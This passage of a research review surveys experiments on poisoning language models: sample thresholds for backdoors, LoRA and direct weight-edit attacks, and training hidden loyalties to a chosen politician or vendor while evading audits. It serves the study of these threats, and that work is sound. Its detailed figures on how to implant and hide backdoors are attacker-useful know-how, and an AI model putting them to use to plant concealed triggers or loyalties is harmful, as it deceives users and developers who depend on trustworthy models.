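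Too much clean data could also weaken the number-list backdoor, but only when there were few poisoned lists. With 500 poisoned lists, the best success rates in two runs were 10 and 24 per cent with 25,000 clean lists, and 0 and 2 per cent with 200,000. The decline began once a training batch contained fewer than one poisoned list on average. With 1,500 poisoned lists, the best rates stayed between 42 and 62 per cent even with 400,000 clean lists added.

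### One word of agreement

The threshold for implanting the same backdoor can depend on how success is measured. Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, paired harmful requests containing a trigger with a single word of agreement, so the training data contained no harmful answers. They added an equal number of refusals to requests without the trigger and varied the total dataset from 1,000 to 10,000 samples. They measured how often the model agreed and how often it went on to give harmful content.

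In Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, the agreement rate approached 100 per cent between 20 and 50 poisoned samples. The share of harmful answers levelled off at 60 to 80 per cent beyond about 50 samples. Neither dataset size nor model size made much difference. GPT-3.5-Turbo also learned to agree almost every time after about 50 samples, but it then stopped writing, and almost none of its answers were harmful, even with 400 samples.

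The threshold also depended on how closely the training requests resembled the test requests. When Tan and colleagues removed all harmful requests from the training data and attached the trigger to harmless ones, the model needed about 150 poisoned samples before it reliably agreed to harmful requests. The smaller Llama model then gave harmful answers only about 20 per cent of the time with the trigger, compared with 5 per cent without it.

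### Earlier work on model size

Before researchers varied the number of poisoned samples separately from their share of the training data, several tested whether larger models are easier to poison. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), the same 100 poisoned samples caused more than twice as many classification errors in a model with 3 billion parameters as in one with 770 million. In a second experiment, meant to degrade the model's output generally, the largest model was less vulnerable.

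Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, looked for a general trend across 24 open-weight models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Every training set had 5,000 examples, including 25 to 100 poisoned ones, and each model trained on its set for five epochs. The results can show whether some models learn more than others from the same data, but they cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share, because the fixed total makes the two change together.

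Larger models generally learned more. The trend was statistically significant for compliance with harmful requests and for a political bias, but neither behaviour had a trigger. The third behaviour was a true backdoor, in which the model wrote insecure code once the date reached a certain year. It showed the same tendency, but the result after five passes had a p-value of 0.129, meaning that a trend at least this strong would arise by chance about one time in eight if size had no effect. Google's Gemma 2 family showed the opposite pattern for the first two behaviours. Excluding that family made the backdoor trend significant, but the researchers decided to exclude it after seeing the results.

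Bowen and colleagues also found that most of the GPT models they tested did not learn the date-triggered backdoor. GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree from 100 poisoned examples. *SilentCall* later found that another date-triggered backdoor required at least 750 poisoned examples, which makes these weak results less surprising.

A newer comparison, *ToxScreen* (2026), found no simple relationship between model size and whether a backdoor worked. A backdoor that changed the sentiment of the model's answers worked at 1, 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters but failed at 7 and 70 billion. One that caused classification errors succeeded almost every time at 1 and 4 billion parameters but only 2 to 15 per cent of the time on Llama-3.1-8B, though that model was among the easiest to train out of refusing. Whether a given dose works thus seems to depend on the combination of model and payload.

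### Why the thresholds differ

The reported requirements range from a few dozen poisoned samples to 1,000 or more.

| Behaviour | Model | Clean data in the runs | Poisoned samples | Result at that number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word of agreement | Llama, 1B and 8B | Up to 10,000 | 20–50 | Agreement near 100% |
| Switch to German | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Up to 100,000 | 50–90 | Success above 80% |
| German learned from number lists | Qwen3-8B | 100,000 | 500 | Average best rate of 21% |
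| German learned from number lists | Qwen3-8B | 100,000 | 1,500 | Average best rate of 78% |
| Unauthorised command | Qwen3-4B | 795–3,181 | About 1,000 | Success of at least 90% common |

The sample counts differ partly because success is defined differently. For the number lists, a researcher who counted any visible effect as success would report 500 samples, and one who required success in three quarters of cases would report up to three times as many. The definition can't explain most of the gap between the German switch and the unauthorised command, however, because their success thresholds, 80 and 90 per cent, are close together.

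Differences in payload and trigger probably help explain the different thresholds. The language-switching backdoor only requires the model to connect an unusual phrase to a skill it already has. The unauthorised-command backdoor requires it to reproduce an exact string, add it to a correct answer and tell one year from others that look almost the same. But a simple trigger does not guarantee a low threshold, since Lamerton and Roger's fixed-trigger backdoor needed several hundred samples.

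Training settings could account for much of the rest. The learning rate alone moved the requirement for the German switch by a factor of 4.5. The number of samples in each batch also differed between the experiments. GPT-3.5-Turbo updated its weights after every sample in the German experiment, so 50 to 90 poisoned samples produced 50 to 90 poisoned updates. Qwen3-4B processed 32 examples per update and passed over the data twice. For a run with 1,000 poisoned and 3,181 clean examples, the number of updates is:

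(1,000 + 3,181) × 2 ÷ 32 ≈ 261

Nearly all of those updates would include some poison. The command needed 11 to 20 times as many poisoned samples as the German switch, but only about 3 to 5 times as many poisoned updates. This fits the hypothesis from the Pythia experiments that the number of successive updates matters, but the number-list experiments are evidence against it. In those experiments, Clarke and colleagues found that 500 poisoned lists had no effect with small batches, which produce more updates, but sometimes worked with larger ones. Perhaps a faint signal, unlike an explicit demonstration, has to appear several times in one batch before the model can learn it.

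Success also depends on which samples are poisoned. Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026), in *Pick Your Poison*, kept the model, the clean data and the number of poisoned samples fixed, and success ranged from 3 to 80 per cent across different selections of samples. A careful attacker may therefore need fewer poisoned samples than the threshold measured with randomly chosen ones. Chance also affects results near a threshold. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), average success rose from 31 to 94 per cent between 15 and 24 poisoned examples, and results varied most between runs at 22.

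None of these studies trained the German switch and the unauthorised command on the same model with the same settings, so it is not yet known how much each factor contributes. The title of the study by Souly and colleagues calls the required number of poisoned samples "near-constant", meaning that it changes little with the amount of clean data when the behaviour, model and training settings stay the same. A developer who found that 70 samples could teach a model to switch languages could expect roughly the same figure after adding ten times as much unrelated clean data, but would still not know how many samples an unauthorised command requires.

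## Experiments with LoRA adapters and direct weight edits

Pallakonda and colleagues stored their unauthorised-command backdoor in a LoRA adapter, which has far fewer weights than the model it modifies. Other researchers have tested how small such an adapter can be, and some have edited a model's weights directly instead of training it. Both approaches can reduce the resources an attack needs, though by much less than one might expect from the number of trained weights.

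### The size of an adapter

For a matrix with n rows and n columns, a rank-r adapter trains 2nr numbers instead of n². When n is 4,096, a rank-16 adapter has 131,072 numbers, or 0.8 per cent as many as the full matrix, and a rank-1 adapter has 8,192, or 0.05 per cent.

The rank also limits what the adapter can do. For an input x, the adapter adds γBAx to the layer's output. Ax is a list of r numbers, so the adapter responds to only r features of the input and can change the output in only r directions. In principle, a simple backdoor might need little more than rank 1, with one feature that detects the trigger and one direction that leads to the payload, because the rest of the model can already process and generate text.

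An adapter with few trained parameters can still change almost every weight in a model. The product of its two small matrices, BA, is the same size as the original weight matrix, and a publisher can permanently add it to the original weights. Wang, Lu and Li (2026) compared a half-billion-parameter model before and after poisoned LoRA training in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* and found that 96.7 per cent of its weights had changed.

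### A threshold of 23 examples

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Travis Lelle trained rank-16 adapters for the open-weight model Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Their ostensible task was to classify messages as harmless or as prompt injections, which are attempts to slip unauthorised instructions into a model's input. The backdoor was meant to make them label an injection as harmless when the trigger came before it. Lelle added 15 to 24 poisoned examples to a fixed set of 546 clean ones, training three adapters at each count, then repeated parts of the experiment on two other models.

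| Model | Poisoned examples | Share of all examples | Average success | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 15 | 2.7% | 31% | 9 points |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 22 | 3.9% | 69% | 22 points |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 23 | 4.0% | 92% | 2 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5 | 0.9% | 26% | 25 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10 | 1.8% | 85% | 10 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15 | 2.7% | 96% | 4 points |
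| Llama 3.2 1B | 25 | 4.4% | 71% | 31 points |

On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, average success first passed 90 per cent at 23 poisoned examples. Lelle gives this threshold as 4.2 per cent because he divides by the 546 clean examples instead of all 569. The paper's introduction pairs 4.2 per cent with 25 examples, but that percentage corresponds to 23. Each run went through its data between five and six times, so the model saw the 23 examples about 130 times in total.

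Every run had the same 546 clean examples, so this design cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share. Fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that the number matters more, but they used different models and payloads.

The runs at a given count differed only in their random seed, which set the choice of poisoned examples, the adapter's starting values and the order of the data. Lelle attributes the wide spread around 22 examples to the choice of examples. That is plausible, but the runs can't rule out the other two factors. Three runs are also few enough for chance to affect the average, which fell from 79 per cent at 21 examples to 69 per cent at 22. With only 60 injections in the test set, one changed answer moves a run's score by 1.7 points.

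The 7-billion-parameter model learned the backdoor from fewer examples than the smaller model. With five examples, its three runs reached 3, 15 and 58 per cent success, and Lelle's introduction cites the best of these. The results at 10 and 15 examples are better evidence because all three runs did well. They agree with the pretraining experiments of Hu and colleagues, in which larger models learned more from the same poisoned data. However, the comparison covers only two sizes from one model family, and *ToxScreen* found no simple trend with model size.

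### What the model took to be the trigger

Lelle's trigger cited a numbered technical standard. To find out what the adapters had learned, he put 42 phrases in front of the test messages. In an adapter trained on 50 poisoned examples, other citations from the same series of standards activated the backdoor 96 per cent of the time, while similarly worded citations of other organisations' standards did so 17 per cent of the time. The model had mostly learned to respond to the name of the series rather than the full phrase. With 20 poisoned examples, the backdoor was weaker and narrower. The exact trigger activated it 53 per cent of the time, and new citations from the series did so 26 per cent of the time.

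Trained on the same data, Llama 3.2 1B instead learned to respond to the first word of the trigger, which is a common word. In the two runs where the backdoor worked well, phrases beginning with that word's letters activated it 84 to 90 per cent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for other phrases. Even a meaningless phrase whose first word started with the same letters activated the backdoor.

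Lelle also tried a trigger that was about twice as long and made mostly of common words. On the smaller Qwen model, 25 examples gave an average success rate of 79 per cent, and only close variants of the phrase activated the backdoor.

Poisoned adapters remained about 95 per cent accurate on ordinary messages, so a standard test would not have revealed the backdoor. But a backdoor that responds to a common word is hard to keep hidden in use. The training data contained no near-miss examples, which have a similar but wrong trigger, so the model could not learn from it which part of the phrase mattered. The threshold of 23 therefore excludes examples that an attacker would probably need for a precise trigger.

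### Rank 8 and rank 1

Reducing the adapter's rank weakened the backdoor but left accuracy on ordinary messages about the same. With 25 poisoned examples, the backdoor's success rate in Lelle's three rank-8 adapters averaged 53 per cent, with little variation between them, while all three rank-32 adapters and a rank-16 adapter reached 100 per cent. Lelle did not test whether more poisoned examples or longer training would have raised the rank-8 rate to 100 per cent, so the result doesn't establish a minimum rank.

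In 2025, Turner and colleagues used a single rank-1 adapter to produce emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrowly harmful data, such as risky financial advice, also starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. They built the models as "model organisms", which are deliberately given a flaw so that researchers can study it. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), which questions how robust the phenomenon is, reuses the setup on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, alongside a rank-32 version with adapters on many more matrices. The rank-1 adapter has a large scaling factor (γ in the formula), so its few trained numbers can still strongly affect the output.

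Emergent misalignment, however, is a general shift in behaviour with no trigger, so a constant push in one direction might be enough to cause it. The rank-1 experiments are evidence that a broad tendency can fit into very few parameters, but they did not test a behaviour that depends on a condition, as a narrow loyalty does.

### Whether LoRA resists backdoors

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, concluded that LoRA is harder to backdoor than full fine-tuning, although the difference was small on the one generative model they tested. LoRA may be harder to backdoor because its low rank limits what an adapter can learn.

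Liang and colleagues base their theoretical argument on how LoRA training begins. The matrix B starts at zero and A starts with random values, so at first the adapter can learn only from the r features that A extracts from the input. This leaves fewer ways for training to separate a triggered input from the same input without the trigger. They argue that the same restriction makes LoRA more vulnerable to untargeted poisoning, in which an attacker adds wrong labels to make the model less accurate. The argument assumes infinitely wide layers, which real networks don't have.

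Most of their experiments used BERT-large, an older and much smaller language model, which they trained to classify sentences. They ran each experiment five times. Rank-8 LoRA resisted the backdoor better than full fine-tuning on most tasks, by up to 30 per cent, and about equally well on one. It also lost more accuracy than full fine-tuning when they flipped training labels at random. Resistance to the backdoor fell as they raised the rank from 4 to 512, which fits Lelle's results. But they trained full fine-tuning and high-rank LoRA at a tenth of the learning rate they used for low-rank LoRA, so rank was not the only difference. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, learning rate had a large effect on the number of poisoned samples needed.

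The test on Llama-3.2-3B is more relevant to current language models. Liang and colleagues poisoned 2 per cent of an instruction dataset with three types of backdoor that make a model comply with harmful requests.

| Type of backdoor | Success with full fine-tuning | Success with LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 90.9% | 84.8% |
| Sleeper Agent | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| VPI | 86.9% | 84.8% |

All six rates are multiples of one ninety-ninth, so the test set probably had 99 prompts and the gaps come to six, four and two answers. Gaps that small would hardly discourage an attacker. In *LoRA-Patch*, Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also easily implanted backdoors through LoRA. They trained rank-32 adapters for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on data that was 5 per cent poisoned, and measured success rates of 69 to 83 per cent across five types of backdoor. Further fine-tuning on clean data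 barely changed the average success rates.

Liang and colleagues recommend the lowest LoRA rank that still performs well. This could help a developer who fine-tunes on other people's data, but it doesn't protect against a malicious publisher, because the publisher chooses the rank.

### Editing weights directly

Someone with access to a model's weights can also implant a backdoor without ordinary training. The method comes from research on model editing, which aims to correct single facts in a finished model. It treats one of the matrices in a layer as a lookup table. An input vector k, called the key, goes in, and the matrix returns a value:

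v = Wk

To change a fact, the editor first finds a new value v′ that would make the model give the desired answer. The editor then looks for a change Δ to the matrix that satisfies

(W + Δ)k ≈ v′

while other keys keep roughly their old values. Finding v′ takes some optimisation, but the second step is a least-squares problem, which a computer can solve directly. Gradient training would instead adjust the weights little by little over many examples.

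Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *BadEdit*, adapted this method to backdoors. A trigger can appear in any sentence, and its key changes with the words around it, so they took keys from 15 examples containing the trigger instead of one. They used clean versions of the same examples to preserve the model's normal answers. The edit took 120 seconds on GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and 380 seconds on GPT-J (6 billion), and success on classification tasks was close to 100 per cent. They found that about 10 examples were enough for a sentiment task, while a fact-checking task needed about 15.

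Li and colleagues report that editing GPT-2-XL took 120 seconds and fine-tuning it took 7,780, but the fine-tuning run used 67,349 examples. Fine-tuning on 15 examples, the same number used for editing, took 200 seconds, only 80 more than editing. Editing's main advantage was reliability. Fine-tuning on 15 examples gave a success rate of 74 per cent, and reaching 97 per cent took 1,500 examples and half an hour. Fine-tuning also cut the model's score on an unrelated question-answering test by about a quarter, while editing left it almost unchanged.

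Two of the four BadEdit payloads forced a particular label, and a third forced a particular word. The fourth was broader. It made the model respond negatively to any topic it was given, and it worked about 96 per cent of the time. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes further BadEdit experiments on models as large as Llama-2-13B.

Wang and colleagues cite more recent work that goes beyond labels, either editing backdoors into generated text or bypassing safety training. They also describe Lazarus, a Microsoft Research method from November 2026 that reprograms a few dormant neurons so that an AI agent takes a harmful action after a trigger.

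Direct weight editing suits backdoors with a fixed trigger word because the word provides a key to edit. A narrow loyalty is triggered by a situation rather than a particular word, and its response has to fit the conversation, so it isn't clear which keys an editor would change or what the new values should be.

### Edits written by a language model

Wang and colleagues tested whether a language model could work out the weight edit by itself. They gave five models the weights of a target network and a description of the backdoor. The models could inspect and change the weights, but they could not run the target network, compute gradients or see examples of the task.

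The largest target was Qwen2.5-0.5B, fine-tuned to sort news articles into four categories. The backdoor was meant to force one of these categories. Only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded. Its edit changed 119,300 weights, or 0.02 per cent of the model, and all 1,710 triggered test articles received the wrong category. Accuracy on ordinary articles fell from 94.8 to 94.5 per cent. The other four editors had success rates between 0.9 and 3.5 per cent, even though one changed 11.3 million weights. All five succeeded on a tiny network that recognises handwritten digits, where Astra changed six weights.

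This attack needs no poisoned samples, but it still takes compute, because a large model has to inspect the weights and write the edit. Wang and colleagues did not measure how much. They also lacked complete records of repeated attempts, so their results show that such an edit is possible, but not how often a request would succeed. The payload was again a fixed label, and the trigger always came at the end of the article.

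### Parameters, memory and computation

A method that trains under 1 per cent as many numbers does not need under 1 per cent of the hardware or computing time. Memory falls less because the frozen weights still have to be loaded. Suppose each weight and each gradient takes 2 bytes, and the optimiser's statistics take another 8 bytes per trained weight. For a model with 8 billion parameters, full fine-tuning needs

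8 billion × (2 + 2 + 8) bytes = 96 GB

With LoRA, the frozen weights take 16 GB of memory, and an adapter 0.8 per cent of the model's size adds at most about 1 GB. That is nearly a sixfold reduction from full fine-tuning, but both methods also store intermediate results, which can take up a lot of memory and reduce LoRA's advantage.

LoRA can save enough memory to fit a training run on one GPU that would otherwise need more. Liang and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model because full fine-tuning of the 8-billion-parameter version would not fit on a single GPU. For small models, LoRA may not save any memory. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, poisoned LoRA training of Qwen2.5-0.5B used 13.4 GiB at its peak, compared with 11.6 GiB for full fine-tuning.

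Computation falls least, since LoRA still needs about two thirds of the FLOP of full fine-tuning. Li and colleagues did not test LoRA, but their measurements on GPT-J show a similar gap between trained parameters and running time:

| Method | Examples | Trained or edited parameters | GPU memory | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 67,349 | 6 billion | 70 GB | 16,190 s |
| Fine-tuning selected layers | 67,349 | 600 million | 54 GB | 13,355 s |
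| BadEdit | 15 | 200 million | 32 GB | 380 s |

Fine-tuning selected layers cut the number of trained parameters by 90 per cent, but memory use by only 23 per cent and time by 18 per cent. BadEdit was far faster, largely because it used 15 examples. Training compute is proportional to the amount of text, so halving the dataset saves an attacker more computation than switching from full fine-tuning to LoRA.

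## Experiments that train in a loyalty to a chosen principal

Lamerton and Roger made the most detailed measurements of what it takes to train in a narrow loyalty. They trained the same loyalty into three models and compared it with a fixed-trigger backdoor.

### One loyalty at three model sizes

Lamerton and Roger used the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, which are open-weight models. The principal was a politician. They wanted the model to give harmful encouragement only when a user showed extreme views that would help this politician if the user acted on them, and to behave as an ordinary assistant in every other conversation.

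Two other language models wrote the 60,237 conversations in the training set. About 65 per cent (roughly 39,000) were positive examples, which had both the activation condition and the chosen politician. The other 21,000 or so were negative examples, in which the model refused. These had either the chosen politician without the condition or the condition with a different politician. LoRA training passed over the set about 1.35 times, so each model trained on around 81,000 conversations, counting repeats.

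Lamerton and Roger also penalised the model for changing its behaviour on ordinary chat. They measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original model gives a possible next token v the probability p(v), and the trained model gives it q(v), then

KL = Σ p(v) × ln(p(v) ÷ q(v))

where the sum covers every possible token. The unit is the nat. If the original model finds two tokens equally likely and the trained model favours one of them by 55 to 45, the divergence is 0.005 nats. The three loyal models averaged 0.002 to 0.004 nats on everyday conversations, so their ordinary answers had hardly changed. Only someone who controls the training run can add such a penalty. An outsider who planted the same conversations in someone else's data might get a less well hidden loyalty.

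The table gives the results for these models and for four further runs on the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Model | Training data | Activation rate | Selectivity for the condition | Selectivity for the principal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Full set | 70.0% | 98.0% | 99% |
| 7B | Full set | 69.5% | 98.5% | 100% |
| 32B | Full set | 70.0% | 97.5% | 100% |
| 7B | Positive examples only | 77.0% | 78.0% | 81% |
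| 7B | Diluted to 12.5% poison | 61.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 7B | Diluted to 6.25% poison | 64.5% | 98.5% | 100% |
| 7B | Diluted to 3.125% poison | 55.5% | 100% | 100% |

Each activation rate comes from 200 test conversations, which leaves an uncertainty of six or seven percentage points either way. A conversation counted as an activation if the model showed the loyalty in any of its turns, so the rate for single answers would be lower. Another language model classified the conversations. Lamerton and Roger checked 50 of its labels and disagreed with five, all false positives, so the true rates may be a little lower.

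Model size made no visible difference, but the training set may have been so large that all three models learned all they could from it. A difference might appear only with smaller sets, so this result does not show that a small model learns a loyalty from as few examples as a large one.

### The price of selectivity

When trained without negative examples, the 7-billion-parameter model activated slightly more often but was much less selective. It misfired in 5 of 100 conversations with users who had no extreme views and in 39 of 100 with users who held extreme views against the politician. The model had apparently learned to respond to extreme views about the politician, whichever side the user took.

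The model also misfired on other politicians. In tests with eight alternatives, it misfired in 9 of 17 conversations about one of them and in none of 11 about another. It tended to misfire most often on those whose politics were most like the principal's. The judge was least reliable on these conversations, and Lamerton and Roger estimate that the overall misfire rate was closer to 13 per cent than the measured 19.

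When Lamerton and Roger trained a model without negative examples, its loyalty to a politician spread to that politician's opponents and to similar politicians. They prevented this with about 21,000 negative examples, a third of the training set, but did not test whether fewer would have been enough. The essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* cites their models as evidence that a trained loyalty does not spread into unintended behaviour, but the model without negative examples is a counterexample.

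Selectivity also depends on the test conversations. The rates in the table come from conversations written by Grok-4, which was not used to write the training data. Lamerton and Roger's blog post on the project gives results for held-out conversations of the same kind as the training data. On these, the 7-billion-parameter model had an activation rate of 93 per cent, but its selectivity for the condition was only 73 per cent. Without negative examples, selectivity was 26 per cent.

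If both sets of figures describe the same models, the unfamiliar style of Grok-4's conversations made the loyalty less active in general. That would lower the activation rate and raise selectivity. The selectivity of 98.5 per cent may therefore overstate how well the model learned when the loyalty should apply.

### A fixed trigger on the same model

For comparison, Lamerton and Roger gave the 7-billion-parameter model a backdoor that made it produce a fixed sentence whenever a message contained a particular phrase. The success rate jumped between 640 and 832 training samples and reached 100 per cent by 896. The loyalty run involved about 81,000 exposures, roughly 90 times as many. Lamerton and Roger attribute the gap to the complexity of the loyal behaviour. They rule out LoRA as the cause because the model learned the backdoor quickly with the same LoRA set-up.

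The gap is smaller if the backdoor also has to be selective. After about 1,024 samples, the model was producing the fixed sentence on 21 per cent of inputs without the phrase. This rate had fallen to 1 per cent by 16,000 samples, close to the 1.5 per cent at which the loyalty misfired when its condition was absent. At that level of selectivity, the ratio is:

81,000 ÷ 16,000 ≈ 5

This figure is rough, partly because the two misfire tests used different kinds of input. The backdoor's misfire rate may have fallen to 1.5 per cent well before 16,000 samples, which would make the gap larger. The loyalty may also have reached its final rates well before the end of its run, which would make the gap smaller. Even so, the backdoor needed far more data to become selective than to start working, so comparing the loyalty with the point where the backdoor first worked exaggerates how much more data a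 loyalty needs.

The loyalty's total may include more training than was needed, whereas the backdoor's threshold is a measured minimum. Lamerton and Roger published no curve of the loyalty's activation rate during training, so the rate might have levelled off after 10,000 conversations or kept rising until the end. The similar results at all three model sizes are consistent with levelling off but don't establish it.

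Even with a full curve, the experiment could not isolate the effect of complexity, because the two behaviours differ in both the cue and the response. The backdoor links an exact phrase to a fixed sentence, while the loyalty links a situation to an answer the model composes. To separate the effects of cue and response, an experimenter would also have to train the other two combinations, a fixed sentence triggered by a situation and a composed answer triggered by an exact phrase.

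The fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues come close to this last case. Their Llama model needed only 100 poisoned samples to learn to comply with harmful requests after a fixed trigger, even though it had to compose each answer and override its safety training. The model and settings were different, but the result suggests that learning to compose harmful answers takes little data. Learning to recognise the right situation and ignore similar ones may account for most of the data the loyalty requires.

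### Diluting the loyalty with clean data

In three further runs on the 7-billion-parameter model, Lamerton and Roger mixed the poisoned conversations with growing amounts of ordinary chat. They held the number of poisoned exposures at about 48,000. At a poisoning rate of 3.125 per cent, the total number of exposures was therefore:

48,000 ÷ 0.03125 ≈ 1.5 million

The activation rate stayed between 55.5 and 64.5 per cent across the three runs, with no steady trend. The loyalty thus persisted despite a large amount of clean data, as the simpler backdoors did in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. The runs do not show what happens with much less poisoned data, because even the original run used a similar amount, with roughly 53,000 exposures to positive examples.

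Dilution may still have weakened the loyalty. The most diluted model's activation rate was 14 points lower than the undiluted model's, a larger difference than the sampling of test conversations would usually produce. But each rate comes from a single training run, so the difference could also be due to chance variation between runs.

A larger difference appeared in tests with Petri, an automated auditing tool in which one language model converses with another to look for bad behaviour. Lamerton and Roger gave Petri both the politician's name and the activation condition. In 20 conversations with each model, the loyalty appeared 10 times in the undiluted 7-billion-parameter model and 0, 3 and 0 times in the diluted models. The other two undiluted models showed it in 40 per cent of conversations, compared with 70 per cent on the written tests.

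These audit rates are hard to interpret because models can give answers that look loyal without any loyalty training. The original 1.5-billion-parameter model gave such answers in 70 per cent of its conversations, more often than the version trained to be loyal. Lamerton and Roger point out that the payload is helping with something the user asks for, and less capable models often help anyway.

They think the results were weak because training produced an especially narrow behaviour, which did not carry over well to conversations unlike the training data. They expect that an attacker with better data could close the gap. More conversations of the same kind might therefore add little, while a smaller but more varied set might do better.

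A large poisoned set is also easier to discover. At a poisoning rate of 3.125 per cent, a random sample of 100 conversations has about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one that is poisoned. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, rate how concerning 100 conversations from each mixture were. In the least diluted mixture, 5 of the 7 conversations given the highest rating were poisoned, compared with 3 of 5 in the next mixture and 1 of 3 in the most diluted. The positive examples were blatant, so a human reviewer who saw even one would have reason to investigate.

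### Broad changes from a few hundred examples

Other researchers have changed a model's general character with much less data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. They generated 3,000 fish recipes with a harmful ingredient and 3,000 harmless recipes for other dishes, then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures in which 10, 20 or 30 per cent of the recipes were harmful. If each harmless recipe appeared once, the 20 per cent mixture would have contained about 750 harmful ones.

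After training on that mixture, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a set of general questions. When the researchers reworded the questions to mention fishing or the sea, misaligned answers appeared, at rates of 1.4, 4.3 and 8.7 per cent for three of the questions. The model had learned a broad change of character that depended on a condition no training example stated. But the effect was too weak to be of much use to an attacker who needed reliable behaviour.

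The effect was stronger when Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure program code with ordinary chat. When instructions asked for a code-like format, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3 per cent of the time with 20 per cent insecure code in the mixture, and 25.0 per cent of the time with 90 per cent. Without the code-like format, the rate stayed below 0.4 per cent in all these mixtures.

Clarke and colleagues obtained a similar result with fewer examples. They trained Qwen3-8B on 970 examples, about 194 of which showed an assistant cheating on the stated grading criterion of a trivial task. The cheating examples came with instructions to care only about passing the grader. When given these instructions after training, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions up to 15.7 per cent of the time, compared with 4.3 per cent for the original model. With ordinary instructions, the trained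 model's rate was 4.5 per cent.

Clarke and colleagues describe earlier work by Betley and colleagues that needed even fewer examples. Training on 90 poisoned examples gave a model a new persona, which appeared with or without the trigger. When the researchers added 3,000 harmless examples written by the model itself, the persona appeared only with the trigger. Here too, making the behaviour selective took far more data than producing it.

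Small datasets do not always work. In another of Betley and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4.1 took on a broad 19th-century persona after training on 208 obsolete bird names, but the effect was much weaker in open-weight models. The number of old names also mattered in Clarke and colleagues' bird-name experiment on Gemma-3-4b-it, a small open-weight model from Google. With 600 old names among 20,000 modern ones, 77.3 per cent of the model's answers to the chosen user had the 19th-century style, compared with 7.7 per cent with 100 old names and the same total.

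None of these models served a principal. The researchers had little control over what a misaligned model would do, whereas someone implanting a loyalty needs the model to favour one party. The experiments do show that a behaviour can appear in many situations without training examples from each.

### Attaching what the model already knows

Training in a persona or a loyalty may take little data and compute if the model can already imitate one, and pretraining text contains many examples of advertisers, lobbyists and partisans who favour someone without admitting it.

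However, a model that can describe how a loyal agent would act may still not act that way in new situations. Lamerton and Roger chose a well-known politician as their principal and trained on tens of thousands of examples, yet their models often refused in the Petri conversations. Familiarity with the principal was not enough to make the loyalty general. It may have reduced the amount of training needed, but their experiment could not show whether it did.

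A direct test would train one loyalty to a famous principal and another to an invented one, using matching data. Some indirect evidence comes from a hackathon on secret loyalties, held by the AI safety organisation Apart Research on 24–26 July 2026 and described in *A framework for detecting secret loyalties in AI*. In *r2_rep*, the participant bookxd (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,372 conversations to favour an invented software vendor when the user worked in a regulated industry. The model could not have known about this vendor beforehand.

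The model recommended the vendor in 59.3 per cent of prompts that did not mention an industry, compared with the 16.7 per cent expected from choosing at random among the six invented vendors. Training in a preference for an unknown principal therefore took at most 1,372 conversations. The training was much less successful at making that preference depend on the mention of a regulated industry. Mentioning an industry from the training data raised the rate by 16.9 points, but mentioning other regulated industries raised it by only 8.5 points, which could easily be chance with 59 prompts.

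Even the increase of 16.9 points is weak evidence that the preference depends on a condition. bookxd reports that one training seed in three produced a statistically significant effect in a comparison model designed to have none. The model's description is also inconsistent, presenting it as loyal in one place and as a reference without a loyalty in another. The strong general preference is therefore better established than the conditional one.

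In *Secret-loyalty model organisms (Track 1)*, another participant, xero91, trained ten loyalties into Qwen2.5-1.5B. The principals included states, companies, a political leader and ideologies, and the payload was always a slanted account of one narrow topic. Activation rates and selectivity for the condition both ranged from 50 to 100 per cent, and selectivity for the principal was always 100 per cent. Two loyalties to ideologies had activation rates of 50 and 92 per cent. This could mean that some principals or topics are harder to train in than others, but each rate appears to come from about 12 test conversations, so chance could explain much of the spread. The model card gives no dataset sizes.

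The difficulty of training in a bias may also depend on whether it is positive or negative. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, ran more than 1,000 evaluations of backdoors that make a model speak well or badly of a chosen topic. Some backdoors activated on planted words and others on the topic itself, however the user phrased the question. A positive bias was hard to produce with either kind of trigger. Topic triggers were generally better than planted words at producing a negative bias, so a trigger based on meaning is not always harder to train than a fixed one.

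Das and colleagues assumed a malicious publisher who can poison any amount of the training data, so a low poisoning rate is unlikely to explain this difficulty. Training a model to praise its principal may be harder than training it to criticise a rival. But it can be done, since *Phantom Transfer* reports steering sentiment towards a chosen entity in four models, using a 52,000-sample instruction dataset.

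### Whether complex behaviour needs more data

The table compares behaviours of different complexity. The figures are amounts that worked in particular experiments, and only the first row comes from a measured threshold.

| Behaviour | Model | Training data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence after a phrase | Qwen 2.5 7B | 896 samples | 100% success, but frequent misfires soon after |
| Fixed sentence after a phrase | Qwen 2.5 7B | 16,000 samples | Misfires down to 1% |
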